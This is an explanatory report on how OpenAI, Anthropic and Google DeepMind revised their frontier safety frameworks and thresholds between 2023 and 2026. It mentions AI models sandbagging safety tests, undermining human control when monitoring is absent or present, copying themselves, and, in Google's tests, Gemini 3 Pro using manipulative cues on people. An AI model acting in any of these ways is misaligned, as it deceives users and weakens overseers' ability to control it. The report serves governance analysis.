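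| "Unknown unknowns" (a search for new kinds of risk) | No longer listed |
| No separate entry | Research categories for sandbagging (underperforming on safety tests) and undermining safeguards |

Research categories are areas that OpenAI studies but has not set High and Critical thresholds for. OpenAI put nuclear and radiological risks there because they are hard to study, not because they would do little damage. Much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and a bomb-maker would also need fissile material and specialized equipment. Mowshowitz, who objected to much else in the rewrite, accepted this change.

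He strongly opposed the demotion of autonomy. In the beta, a model reached Critical if it could "profitably survive and replicate in the wild" with minimal human instruction. OpenAI would then have had to stop developing it, apart from safety work, until its safeguards had reduced the risk. In version 2, OpenAI considered the threat models for replication too immature to track, and proposed making replication a tracked category as its response. Finding that a model had this ability would therefore apparently lead to another revision of the framework, rather than the halt in development that the beta required.

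Version 2 still tracks AI self-improvement but raises the threshold for Critical. Under the beta, a model was Critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding a way to double the efficiency of computing. Version 2 requires either a "superhuman" research agent or a sustained speed-up in which a generation's worth of progress takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024. OpenAI's example is four weeks per generation, sustained for several months.

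The second test is only a backstop to the first, but it would take effect very late. Mowshowitz calculated that if "several months" means about three, OpenAI would have passed through three generations of models before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold, and probably more, because each generation could speed up the next.

### From four levels to two

OpenAI also removed the Low and Medium levels, saying they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is nearly right, since neither level required safeguards, but Medium was also the level to which safeguards had to reduce a dangerous model's risk.

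Under the beta, OpenAI was to score each model with and without safeguards, and could release it only if the score with safeguards was Medium or lower. Under version 2, High and Critical describe what the model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI judges separately whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, when it had previously ruled out anything above medium. The change is smaller than it sounds because the old limit applied to the score with safeguards in place, so OpenAI could already release a model with High abilities if its safeguards were good enough. Mowshowitz also concluded that this was not a functional change. He welcomed the more detailed plan for High models but considered its safeguards inadequate.

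OpenAI did change how it checks safeguards. It used to rerun the capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Suppose a model can answer 100 dangerous questions but has been trained to refuse them. It scores close to zero on the second test and looks harmless, but a jailbreak could still extract all 100 answers. OpenAI now calls that method "flawed" and assesses each safeguard directly, for instance by having specialists try to break it.

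Stein-Perlman considered this a real improvement and found the new structure "more sensible". He also welcomed the attention to models that might act against OpenAI's wishes inside the company, a danger that got one sentence in the beta. But he complained that OpenAI never said how much assurance is enough. The phrase "sufficiently minimize" would fit any level of danger. On AI Lab Watch, his post was subtitled "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate".

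Cutting the four levels to two also left outsiders with less information. Previously, they could see a model move from Low to Medium and know that High was next. Now OpenAI's decisions don't distinguish between models below High, so readers have to check the individual test results to see whether a model came close.

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected to a less noticeable change. In the beta, OpenAI had promised to test versions of its models fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. In version 2, it bases its testing methods on the access attackers are likely to have, and gives fine-tuning as an example for models whose weights it plans to release. "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," Adler wrote, though he was glad overall that the company had updated the framework.

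OpenAI's reasoning makes sense for people who use a model only through ChatGPT, because they can't retrain it, but it makes less sense for a thief who steals the weights, a danger OpenAI takes seriously elsewhere in the same document. Dropping the promise to test fine-tuned versions may have made little practical difference, however, because according to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI had ignored the promise while it was in force.

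### The biological thresholds side by side

The changes to the biological definitions matter most for the decisions of 2025, because OpenAI made its first precautionary determination under the new ones:

| Level | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | The model enables an expert to develop a novel threat, **or** it gives anyone with basic training in a relevant field meaningfully improved help that enables them to create a CBRN threat | The model gives novices with a basic technical background meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, that enables them to create a known biological or chemical threat |
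| Critical | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, **or** it enables anyone at all to create a known CBRN threat, **or** it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a CBRN threat without human intervention | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, **or** it can complete the full engineering or synthesis cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |

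The beta had a clause about experts at both the High and Critical levels. OpenAI deleted the one at High and kept the one at Critical almost word for word.

The deletion leaves a gap for models that can help a trained virologist design a new pathogen that is not especially dangerous. Such a model was High under the beta, but under version 2 this ability makes it neither High nor Critical. OpenAI had included the case in 2023 because a weak novel threat is "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", against which vaccines and other defenses may not exist.

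OpenAI's change log doesn't list the deletion, which supports Mowshowitz's warning that the log is incomplete. The new general definitions of the two levels probably explain the deletion. High now means a model makes existing kinds of threat worse, and Critical means it creates a new kind of severe threat, so a new but weak threat fits neither level.

Version 2 treats two other cases as less serious. Under the beta, a model that enabled an untrained person to create a known threat was Critical. Under version 2 it would normally be High, because it would also help people with basic training. OpenAI would then need safeguards against misuse before release, but could continue developing the model without them. A model that could make a chemical weapon from start to finish without human help no longer reaches Critical on that ground, because the relevant clause now covers only biological threats.

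The new baseline, fixed at 2021, may instead make High easier to reach. The beta's definition of High did not say which tools to compare a model with, so an evaluator could have set a higher bar by choosing the latest search engines and chatbots.

OpenAI's biological thresholds are now clearer, and Mowshowitz thought they had been "strengthened", but there are fewer ways to meet them, so a model that doesn't help novices can do more before it triggers any safeguards. The thresholds are also still vague on the main point, which is how many novices a model must enable to count as High. As Stein-Perlman noted, it could mean 0.01% of them or all of them.

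The deletion also affects how to read the ChatGPT agent decision. Specialists found that the agent gave no significant uplift in designing new threats. Under the beta, a finding on that question could have decided whether the agent was rated High, but by July 2025 only the clause about novices could.

### A Critical threshold that became easier to reach

In cybersecurity, OpenAI changed the Critical definition in the opposite direction, making it easier to meet. Under the beta, a model could qualify by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. Version 2 requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Mowshowitz called the cyber thresholds essentially unchanged, but a real model could break many important systems, while one that can break all software may never exist.

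OpenAI was still using the April 2025 wording in August 2026, when it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached Critical. Eleven days later, it announced another rewrite. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said that most of the framework dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems it was building. That is an odd description of a document whose criteria, levels and categories OpenAI had reworked in 2025, but it does fit the other half of the Critical cyber definition, on planning and carrying out new kinds of attack from a single high-level goal, which OpenAI had not changed since the beta.

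## What did Anthropic change before and after its first threshold decision?

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy three times before it applied ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and five times in the next fourteen months. Before the decision, it changed how it would recognize a dangerous model and which attackers its security had to prevent from stealing one. Afterwards, it changed what it promises to do once a model crosses a threshold.

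### Version 2.0 and the meaning of a safety level

Anthropic modeled its AI safety levels (ASLs) on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In 2023, it used "ASL-3" for both a set of safeguards and a class of models. An "ASL-3 model" either made a deliberate catastrophe substantially more likely or showed early signs of being able to copy itself without human help. The threshold for self-copying was success on half of a listed set of tasks.

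In version 2.0, from October 2024, Anthropic used "ASL" only for safeguards. Capability thresholds described what a model could do, and each required particular safeguards. For a model that could do a junior AI researcher's job, for example, Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security against theft but did not automatically require the ASL-3 measures against misuse.

Anthropic also stopped treating self-replication as a trigger. Under version 1.0, a model that completed, say, 60% of the replication tasks would have been an ASL-3 model on that score alone. Under version 2.0, Anthropic looked instead for the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. If a model reached this "checkpoint", Anthropic would test it further and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but wouldn't have to apply them yet.

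Anthropic explained in its changelog that it had used replication partly to have some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were. It no longer thought that replication at the level it had first chosen called for ASL-3. So a 2023 finding that a model had crossed this threshold could have been correct under the rules, even though Anthropic would later not have considered it a reason for stronger safeguards.

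Anthropic also stopped choosing its tests in advance, as it had under version 1.0. Version 2.0 instead required it to argue that a model was far enough from each threshold, using threat models, test results, attempts to draw out the model's full abilities, and forecasts of later improvements. Anthropic's reasons were that tests written in advance may miss new risks or be stricter than the danger warrants, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

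An overall argument can include evidence that nobody foresaw, which helps when tests go out of date within months. But it is harder to reuse than a list of tasks. Anyone with the list can check whether a later model also passes half the tasks, while comparing two arguments requires judging how the company weighed each piece of evidence.

At the same time, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and listed four lapses:

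- It had finished one round of tests three days late.
- It had replaced some of the autonomy tasks without updating the policy, which one reading of the policy required.
- It had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model.
- In one area, it had not designed its tests to leave the required safety margin, a sixfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms).

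Anthropic judged the risk minimal in all four cases and concluded that it needed better tracking and more flexible rules. It then doubled the maximum interval between tests to six months and removed the sixfold margin, relaxing the rules it had failed to follow in two of the four cases. These changes may well be sensible, since a rushed test is worth little, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is revising its rules because of what it has learned or to avoid being bound by them.

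Anthropic retained its central promise through these changes, repeating in *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it would not train or deploy models without safeguards that keep risks below acceptable levels.

### Two revisions in the eight weeks before ASL-3

In 2023, Anthropic promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before it first trained a model that needed ASL-3, so that it would know what to look for before building anything more dangerous. In version 2.1, on 31 March 2025, it replaced this promise with one to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. Anthropic reasoned that capability thresholds don't fall into neat levels, so a rule about "the next level" only added complexity.

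Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* (2025) criticized the change on the day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. An Anthropic spokesperson told the publication that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to version 2.0. After publication, Anthropic added that it had in fact defined the ASL-4 capability thresholds. Obsolete replied that the original promise also covered detailed tests for warning signs.

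Anthropic made this change somewhat quietly. It recorded the decision in the changelog at the back of the policy, but on the web page where it summarizes each version, it mentioned the new promise and not the one it had dropped.

By the time Anthropic released Opus 4, it had published CBRN-4, the next weapons threshold, and tested the model against it, so it had some idea of what to look for. But it had not described the safeguards that threshold would require. In version 2.2, Anthropic wrote that it expected CBRN-4 to require ASL-4 and planned to explain what that would involve "in a future update", which it never published.

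Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3, but its rules treated an undecided case like a crossed threshold. It is therefore too generous to say that Anthropic technically kept its word, a possibility that a reader raised in a comment on a forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. If precautionary cases didn't count, Anthropic could have postponed defining ASL-4 for as long as its tests remained inconclusive.

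Version 2.2 followed on 14 May, eight days before Anthropic activated ASL-3, and narrowed the required protection against theft by insiders. Previously, ASL-3 security had to protect the model weights from all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. The revision also excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defined as anyone who had lasting access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. For example, security no longer had to protect the weights from an engineer who could request an hour's access to a server running the model. It still had to protect them from employees without such access.

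Anthropic argued that the dangers behind ASL-3 didn't justify stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Its biological threat model involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and a jailbreak that anyone could copy was more likely to lead to that than theft was. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected the day after the release. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* (2025), he wrote that "quietly lowering the bar at the last minute" was not how safety policies should work. He doubted that the change was minor, because Anthropic had not disclosed how many employees had this kind of access. Outside hackers also often break in by taking over an employee's account, so a company that can't stop its own engineers may not be able to stop criminals either. A thief with some other motive might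 spread the model widely, which would bring back the danger that Anthropic associated with jailbreaks.

His more serious suspicion was that Anthropic's security had met the new standard but not the old one, in which case the company might have been breaking its own policy until it changed the policy. He had no proof, and he allowed that Anthropic might have met the old standard with temporary measures that were too burdensome to keep. He didn't think slightly weaker security for Opus 4 mattered much in itself, and was more worried about what ASL-3 would have to protect later.

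In February 2026, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic wrote that people had disagreed about what ASL-3 security was for. Some thought it should stop even skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't need to stop sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met this less demanding standard even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

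This makes the innocent explanation of the timing less convincing, though it doesn't show that Anthropic broke its policy. If, by 14 May, Anthropic had already made its early decision to launch Opus 4 under ASL-3, it rewrote the standard knowing that it would soon have to meet it, and the rewrite settled an internal disagreement in favor of the version it could meet. Its argument about jailbreaks may still be correct, but it would have been more convincing six months earlier.

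### Version 3.0 and the promise behind a threshold

Under version 2.2, Anthropic had several duties if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards before they were ready. It first had to find interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking certain answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. If it couldn't, it had to withdraw the model and offer a weaker one or, where the problem was security, delete the weights. It also had to pause training of any model at least as capable until ASL-3 security was in place. Anthropic expected to need the harshest steps only rarely, and a footnote let it lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without similar ones.

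Nine months after the Opus 4 decision, in version 3.0, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. For the two weapons thresholds, the difference looks like this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's promise in version 2.2 | Its own plan in version 3.0 | Its recommendation to the industry in version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic: help for people with undergraduate-level training | ASL-3 | Maintain or improve ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
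| Higher: help for expert teams | ASL-4, which it had not yet defined | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses, plus proposals to policymakers on detecting such threats | A similar argument that also covers well-resourced attackers, probably with security that can stop states from stealing the weights |

Anthropic's promise at the basic threshold still holds, and the company had already kept it. At the higher threshold, Anthropic now promises to extend protections it already has. It moved the much harder task of defending its models against states into the recommendations, which it said it "cannot commit to following" on its own.

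Anthropic justified this by citing a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful company stops to build safeguards while others carry on, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research and influence events. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. It had taken a harder line in 2023, writing that catastrophic risks from other companies' models would not make such risks acceptable in its own.

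Anthropic also stopped defining future safety levels. It still uses "ASL-3" for its current protections, but it now considers lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer should be able to argue. It therefore abandoned ASL-4 without defining that level's safeguards.

Anthropic also changed how it handles doubt about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Version 3.4 of its policy, from July 2026, doesn't contain the rule that led Anthropic to apply ASL-3 to Opus 4 when it was unsure. Instead, Anthropic promises that its Risk Reports, published every three to six months, will discuss whether it believes it has crossed the relevant thresholds. The reports also cover the overall danger from its models, the safeguards in place, and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic can still take precautions when the evidence is unclear,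 and it has promised to keep them at the basic threshold, but its policy no longer requires them for a new threshold.

A central reason for Anthropic's rewrite was doubt about how risky its models were. It had hoped that models would reach thresholds clearly enough to persuade governments and other companies to act. Instead, it found itself in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such a study ends.

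The old rule worked quite well despite this ambiguity in May 2025, because Anthropic could implement ASL-3 at what it called "reasonable costs". At higher thresholds, the same rule could have forced a long pause on equally unclear evidence. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it rejected that option as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

### The argument over version 3.0

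Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of these frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite, argued that the old promises had begun to do harm. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would reach the upper thresholds within two years, and people generally understood the policy to require protection against state-backed thieves at that point. Karnofsky saw no way to build that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or causing a similar delay by slowing it.

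He thought the old policy had led Anthropic to make its models much harder to jailbreak on biological topics than it otherwise would have, because the goal was ambitious but achievable and many teams had to cooperate to reach it. But the goals for ASL-4 were so far out of reach that nobody had a useful next step. The company could try long shots that would probably waste resources, or improve security bit by bit and hope that the requirement didn't take effect soon.

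He also described feeling strong pressure to find that models lacked the relevant abilities, since finding otherwise could greatly damage the company with little benefit to the public. He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls.

In May 2025, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 was below the CBRN-4 threshold, under a policy that made the opposite finding very expensive for the company. The finding may well be right, but Anthropic had a conflict of interest in making it, and a senior insider has since confirmed that this concern was more than theoretical. The conflict matters to anyone who wants to rely on the company's past decisions.

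Anthropic's remedy was to make an unwelcome finding less costly. Another would have been to let someone else make it. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund, who wrote the assessment for GovAI, pointed out that the policy requires outside review of Risk Reports only under narrow conditions, so that Anthropic is largely "grading its own homework". (In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request such reviews.)

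Williams and Freund of GovAI were at first rather negative about version 3.0 but became more positive as they studied it. Their main concern was that, without the promise to pause, Anthropic was more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering the same transparency. But they had never thought a pause likely, the footnote about competitors had always made the promise conditional, and Anthropic had kept all its existing safeguards. On balance, they preferred honesty about the company's constraints to promises it wouldn't keep.

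Williams and Freund thought a pause would be a credible signal of danger and could have pushed others to act, but Karnofsky expected a company that stopped on unclear evidence to look as if it were raising a false alarm. The ASL-3 episode gives his view some support, because nine months later, after a large trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. But Anthropic gave up fairly little in that episode. Giving up months of revenue would send a much stronger signal, and no company has tried it.

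Some of the anger was about the impression that Anthropic had bound itself to pause. GovAI's writers faulted the company for not correcting that impression, and Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible. But he complained that people treated the policy as sacred and any loosening of it as dishonorable, when he had always expected to replace the first version.

Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments", but he gave it credit for doing so openly. He thought this showed more integrity than silently breaking the promises later, and especially more than silently changing the policy right before a release. By that standard, version 3.0 was a more honest revision than version 2.2, though it gave up far more.

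Five weeks later, in version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Anthropic already had this freedom, and because it is not a commitment to pause, outsiders cannot hold the company to it.

### How the weapons thresholds changed

While the argument was mostly about promises, Anthropic was also rewriting the thresholds themselves:

| Version | Basic threshold | Higher threshold |
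|---|---|---|
| 2.2, May 2025 | CBRN-3: significantly helping people with basic technical backgrounds to create or obtain and deploy CBRN weapons | CBRN-4: substantially improving the weapons development of moderately resourced state programs |
| 3.0, February 2026 | The same kind of help for the same people, but only with chemical or biological weapons that have "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Significantly helping threat actors, such as expert-backed teams, with chemical or biological weapons that could do damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19 |
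| 3.3 and 3.4, May and July 2026 | Unchanged | Replacing the scarce experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19 |

The basic threshold still concerns someone like the biology graduate, but it is narrower in several ways. A model that helps the graduate build a radiological "dirty bomb" would have met CBRN-3 but falls outside the new threshold. So does a model that helps make enough nerve agent to kill a dozen people, if a dozen deaths don't count as catastrophic. Writers at GovAI noted that Anthropic had removed nuclear and radiological weapons from the threshold without explaining why, and guessed that it now considered a catastrophe from them unlikely.

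In version 3.0, Anthropic also settled the old inconsistency over whether a model must help with deployment. It kept only the stricter wording, which requires such help. Read literally, the threshold no longer covers a model that helps the graduate produce a pathogen but not spread it.

The basic threshold in version 3.4 also drops the 2023 baseline and the assumption that the attacker has funding and up to a year, so an evaluator could now find that a new model adds little to the AI tools people already have. The old wording was only part of the test, however. In version 2.2, Anthropic admitted that it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold, and kept a confidential list of the abilities that would lead it to act.

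The higher threshold changed more. For CBRN-4, Anthropic had in mind a team with the skills of new PhD biologists that could nearly match a world-class state weapons program with the model's help. Version 3.0 no longer limited the threshold to states but required a far deadlier weapon. In May 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold again. It now asks whether a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programs could use the model to do the whole job, from design to release, without recruiting the leading specialist it would otherwise need, one of perhaps a few hundred. The baseline for this threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

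Whether the May 2026 wording is easier or harder to meet than the February wording depends on the model. A model that could fully replace the specialist, but only for a pathogen about as harmful as COVID-19, would meet the May threshold but not the February one, which required much greater damage. A model that gave an expert team significant help with something far worse than COVID-19, but left the team still needing the specialist, would meet the February threshold but not the May one. A finding under either wording therefore doesn't settle whether a model meets the other.

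In May, Anthropic changed wording that had been in force for three months. Its only published reason was that the new wording would "better track the threat model of concern". That may be right, since a question about replacing a specialist is more concrete than one about "significant" help.

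## How have Google DeepMind's capability levels changed across versions?

Every version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has had seven capability levels, but no two versions have had the same seven. Google rewrote the biological level six months before Gemini 2.5 Deep Think triggered that level's alert in August 2025, and again seven weeks afterward. The table follows each level from Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* through *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) to *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026). "ML R&D" stands for machine learning research and development.

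| What the level covers | 1.0, May 2024 | 2.0, February 2025 | 3.0, September 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring resources and running copies of itself | Autonomy 1 | Dropped | | |
| Helping people with few resources or skills to make weapons | Bio amateur enablement 1 | Reworded and extended to all CBRN weapons, as CBRN uplift 1 | Reworded | Unchanged, with a lower Tracked Capability Level (TCL) added |
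| Helping experts develop new biological threats | Bio expert enablement 1 | Dropped | | |
| Automating cyberattacks | Cyber autonomy 1 | Reworded | Dropped | |
| Helping people carry out severe cyberattacks | Cyber enablement 1 | Reworded, as cyber uplift 1 | Reworded | Unchanged |
| Speeding up AI research | ML R&D 1 | Reworded | Reworded | Unchanged |
| Fully automating AI research | ML R&D 2 | Reworded | Reworded | Unchanged |
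| Undermining human control if nobody monitors the model's reasoning | | Instrumental reasoning 1 added | Kept | Turned into a TCL |
| Undermining human control despite monitoring | | Instrumental reasoning 2 added | Kept | Dropped |
| Manipulating people | | | Harmful manipulation 1 added | Unchanged |

In version 3.1, Google also merged the risk areas for AI research and misalignment (the danger that a model works against the people in charge of it).

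Google DeepMind explained in a footnote to version 2.0 that its new section on misalignment covered most of the serious risk from autonomy. In October 2024, Anthropic had stopped treating a model's ability to copy itself as a trigger for safeguards. Google DeepMind did the same in February 2025, and OpenAI followed in April.

### The biological level

In version 1.0, a model reached the amateur level if it could significantly enable "a non-expert to develop known biothreats". The expert level covered helping people with at least a PhD develop new ones.

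To reach this level in version 2.0, a model had to substantially increase the ability of "a low-resourced actor" to "cause a mass casualty event". This definition was wider than the previous one because it added chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons and described the attacker by resources instead of expertise, so a skilled biologist with little money now counted. But it was narrower in requiring that the harm involve mass casualties.

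Google DeepMind clearly narrowed its framework when it removed the expert level. A model that could help a well-funded team of virologists design a new pathogen would have met a threshold in 2024 but no longer would. Google DeepMind gave no reason for the removal in the framework. OpenAI deleted a similar clause two months later.

Version 3.0 widened the group of attackers to "low to medium resourced actors" but required the model's help to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Previously, an increase in someone's ability was enough.

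Expected harm normally means the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a model raises the biology graduate's chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%, and a successful attack kills 10,000 people. Under version 2.0, an evaluator would mainly ask whether tripling the chance is a "substantial" increase. Under version 3.0, the number of people who would try may also matter. The model adds 2,000 expected deaths a year (10 × 0.02 × 10,000) if ten people try each year, but 20 (0.1 × 0.02 × 10,000) if one person tries every ten years.

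The model is the same in both cases, so a determination under the new wording depends partly on estimates about the world. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) calls the company's estimates of harm "highly uncertain". None of the four versions defines "severe" numerically.

### The cyber levels

Version 1.0 had one level for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organizations with weak security. It had another for a model "enabling an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks", such as shutting down a power grid.

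Version 2.0 widened both cyberattack levels. A model now met the automation level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of a complete attack, with full automation as just one example. The other level now covered help for anyone, not only amateurs, and required the model to cut the cost or resources needed for a high-impact attack at least tenfold compared with the AI tools of 2024.

In version 3.0, Google dropped the automation level and removed the tenfold test from the remaining level, which requires "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm at severe scale. A model that makes attacks on small companies very cheap now counts only if those attacks add up to severe harm.

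By contrast, the change of baseline makes the capability level easier to reach, because Google now compares a model with a world without generative AI. Suppose an attack costs $1 million without generative AI, $500,000 with the AI tools of 2024 and $80,000 with a new model. The model cuts the cost by a factor of 6.25 compared with the 2024 tools, which would not have met the old test, but by a factor of 12.5 compared with no generative AI. Whether version 3.0 is easier or harder to meet overall depends on how much harm Google thinks the cheaper attacks would do.

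### What did "sharpening" mean?

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* that Google had sharpened its definitions to "identify the critical threats that warrant the most rigorous governance and mitigation strategies". In other words, Google wanted to reserve its capability levels for the worst dangers. It did not generally make the wording more exact, and it removed some of the framework's few numbers.

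Google DeepMind's capability level for speeding up AI research changed between versions 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0. In version 1.0, a model reached the level if it *could* significantly accelerate research, for example by tripling the pace of algorithmic progress. In version 2.0, the model "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, for example by doubling the 2020 to 2024 rate. In version 3.0, the model "has been used" to accelerate it substantially "from historical rates", with no number given. Read literally, the version 3.0 wording means a model can't reach the level until the acceleration has already happened, so safeguards triggered by the level would come late.

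Google made the level for full automation more concrete. It previously required a model to automate "the AI R&D pipeline". Now a model must be able to do the work of "any team of researchers at Google" trying to improve AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost. But "any team" could mean a single team or every team, which would be very different thresholds.

### How the early-warning alert works

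Google leaves a gap between the alert threshold and the capability level because a model can improve a lot between two rounds of tests.

Version 1.0 gave figures for this safety buffer. Google aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. It would design the tests so that a model set off the alert before it came within the same distance of the level. For example, if a model would reach the level at 60 units of effective compute, the alert must go off by 10 units. A model with 9 units might not set it off, but the next test would come by 54 units, when the alert would go off with the model still below the level.

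Google DeepMind dropped these figures in version 2.0 and promised to test its most powerful models "regularly". Version 3.0 tied the assessments to a new model's first release outside the company and to later versions that are materially more capable. The glossary in version 3.1 places alert thresholds only "marginally earlier" than the capability levels, and Google doesn't say how much earlier.

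An alert is therefore a forecast that a model may soon reach a CCL. After an alert, Google examines how close the model is, with help from outside experts if needed. If the evidence is inconclusive, Google labels the model "cannot rule out being at the CCL" and applies safeguards on that basis. Google initially treated Deep Think this way.

Under version 3.1, Google may also respond to an alert by changing the alert threshold, if the model is still far from the capability level and its risks are acceptable. This makes sense if the old tests were too easy. But a later model could then get the same score without setting off an alert, so outsiders can't measure progress by counting alerts unless they know what the threshold was for each one.

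Google has also weakened its plan for a model whose safeguards aren't ready. In version 1.0, it wrote that it "would" put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as more precise testing. In version 2.0, the response "may" include a hold. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 don't mention a hold, although Google still promises not to release a model outside the company until an internal body has accepted the remaining risk.

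### What did later Gemini models reach?

In its November 2025 report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google also settled the question it had left open about Deep Think, saying that further analysis "confirmed that the CCL was not met" for CBRN. Google didn't include that analysis or say whether it had applied the old or new wording of the level.

Gemini 3 Pro did not trigger the CBRN alert, although it beat Deep Think on LAB-Bench, a public set of laboratory-biology questions. Google found no significant change from earlier models on a virology test. Experts who worked through attack scenarios found that the model offered minimal uplift over the web, mostly by saving time. Outside testers thought the model could save trained users time but gave others little help and sometimes made them do worse.

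Google wrote that its updated framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm". Google also had new preliminary results from a randomized trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which tested whether language models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, help novices in a real laboratory. The framework's wording, the evidence and the model had all changed at once, so an outsider can't tell which explains why the model didn't trigger the alert. Google kept its CBRN safeguards in place as a precaution.

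Google's older cyber tests include 12 hard challenges, each covering a single step of an attack, such as exploiting a known software flaw. The Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11. Two of the 11 solutions used unintended shortcuts, but Google counted them because its experts thought the model could probably have solved those challenges properly.

That score put Gemini 3 Pro above the alert threshold. Google then tested it on 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks, from finding a way in to moving through the network, and it completed none. Based on these preliminary results, Google concluded that the model was below the capability level. The results are good evidence that the model couldn't carry out such attacks alone, but weaker evidence about how much it could help a skilled attacker who does some of the steps.

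Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think had already triggered the same alert, and so did Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose model card ConductAtlas reproduced. None of the four models reached the capability level. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only about half as many of the hard challenges as Gemini 3 Pro, so a model can evidently trigger the alert well before it reaches the level.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assessed a newer model against both the company's critical and tracked levels. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, though some parts of the work were becoming automated with humans still involved. Under version 3.1's wording, a model that hasn't substantially accelerated AI progress is below the acceleration level.

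Later that month, Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon*, introduced what he called Google's strongest model, with state-of-the-art cybersecurity abilities. Cyber defenders got it first (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first*), and Google opened it to developers and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). A staged release is a safeguard rather than a threshold determination, since Google might choose one whether a model had reached the cyber level or only set off the alert.

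Version 3.1 was the latest on Google DeepMind's list in July 2026, and the October report on Argon still uses the two tiers introduced in that version.

### The harmful manipulation level

Google added a manipulation level five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" by interacting with people, and if this ability is likely to result in additional expected harm at severe scale. The other misuse levels have the same harm condition. Google labels the manipulation level exploratory and warns that it may change substantially.

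Google accepts that manipulation causes harm slowly and that society can defend itself. OpenAI's framework excludes risks whose harm is neither instantaneous nor irremediable, but Google used the same reasoning only to argue against very costly security for the model's weights.

The first of Google's two tests of Gemini 3 Pro measured how often the model tries to manipulate people. A chatbot played a user who had to make a decision, and Google counted the manipulative cues in Gemini's replies. Gemini 3 Pro used them more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even when told only to help the user decide.

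Second, Google tested whether the manipulation attempts worked. It recruited 610 people in the UK through the research platform Prolific. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot that was told to win them over to a particular position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Google measured people's opinions before and after, and whether they were willing to sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

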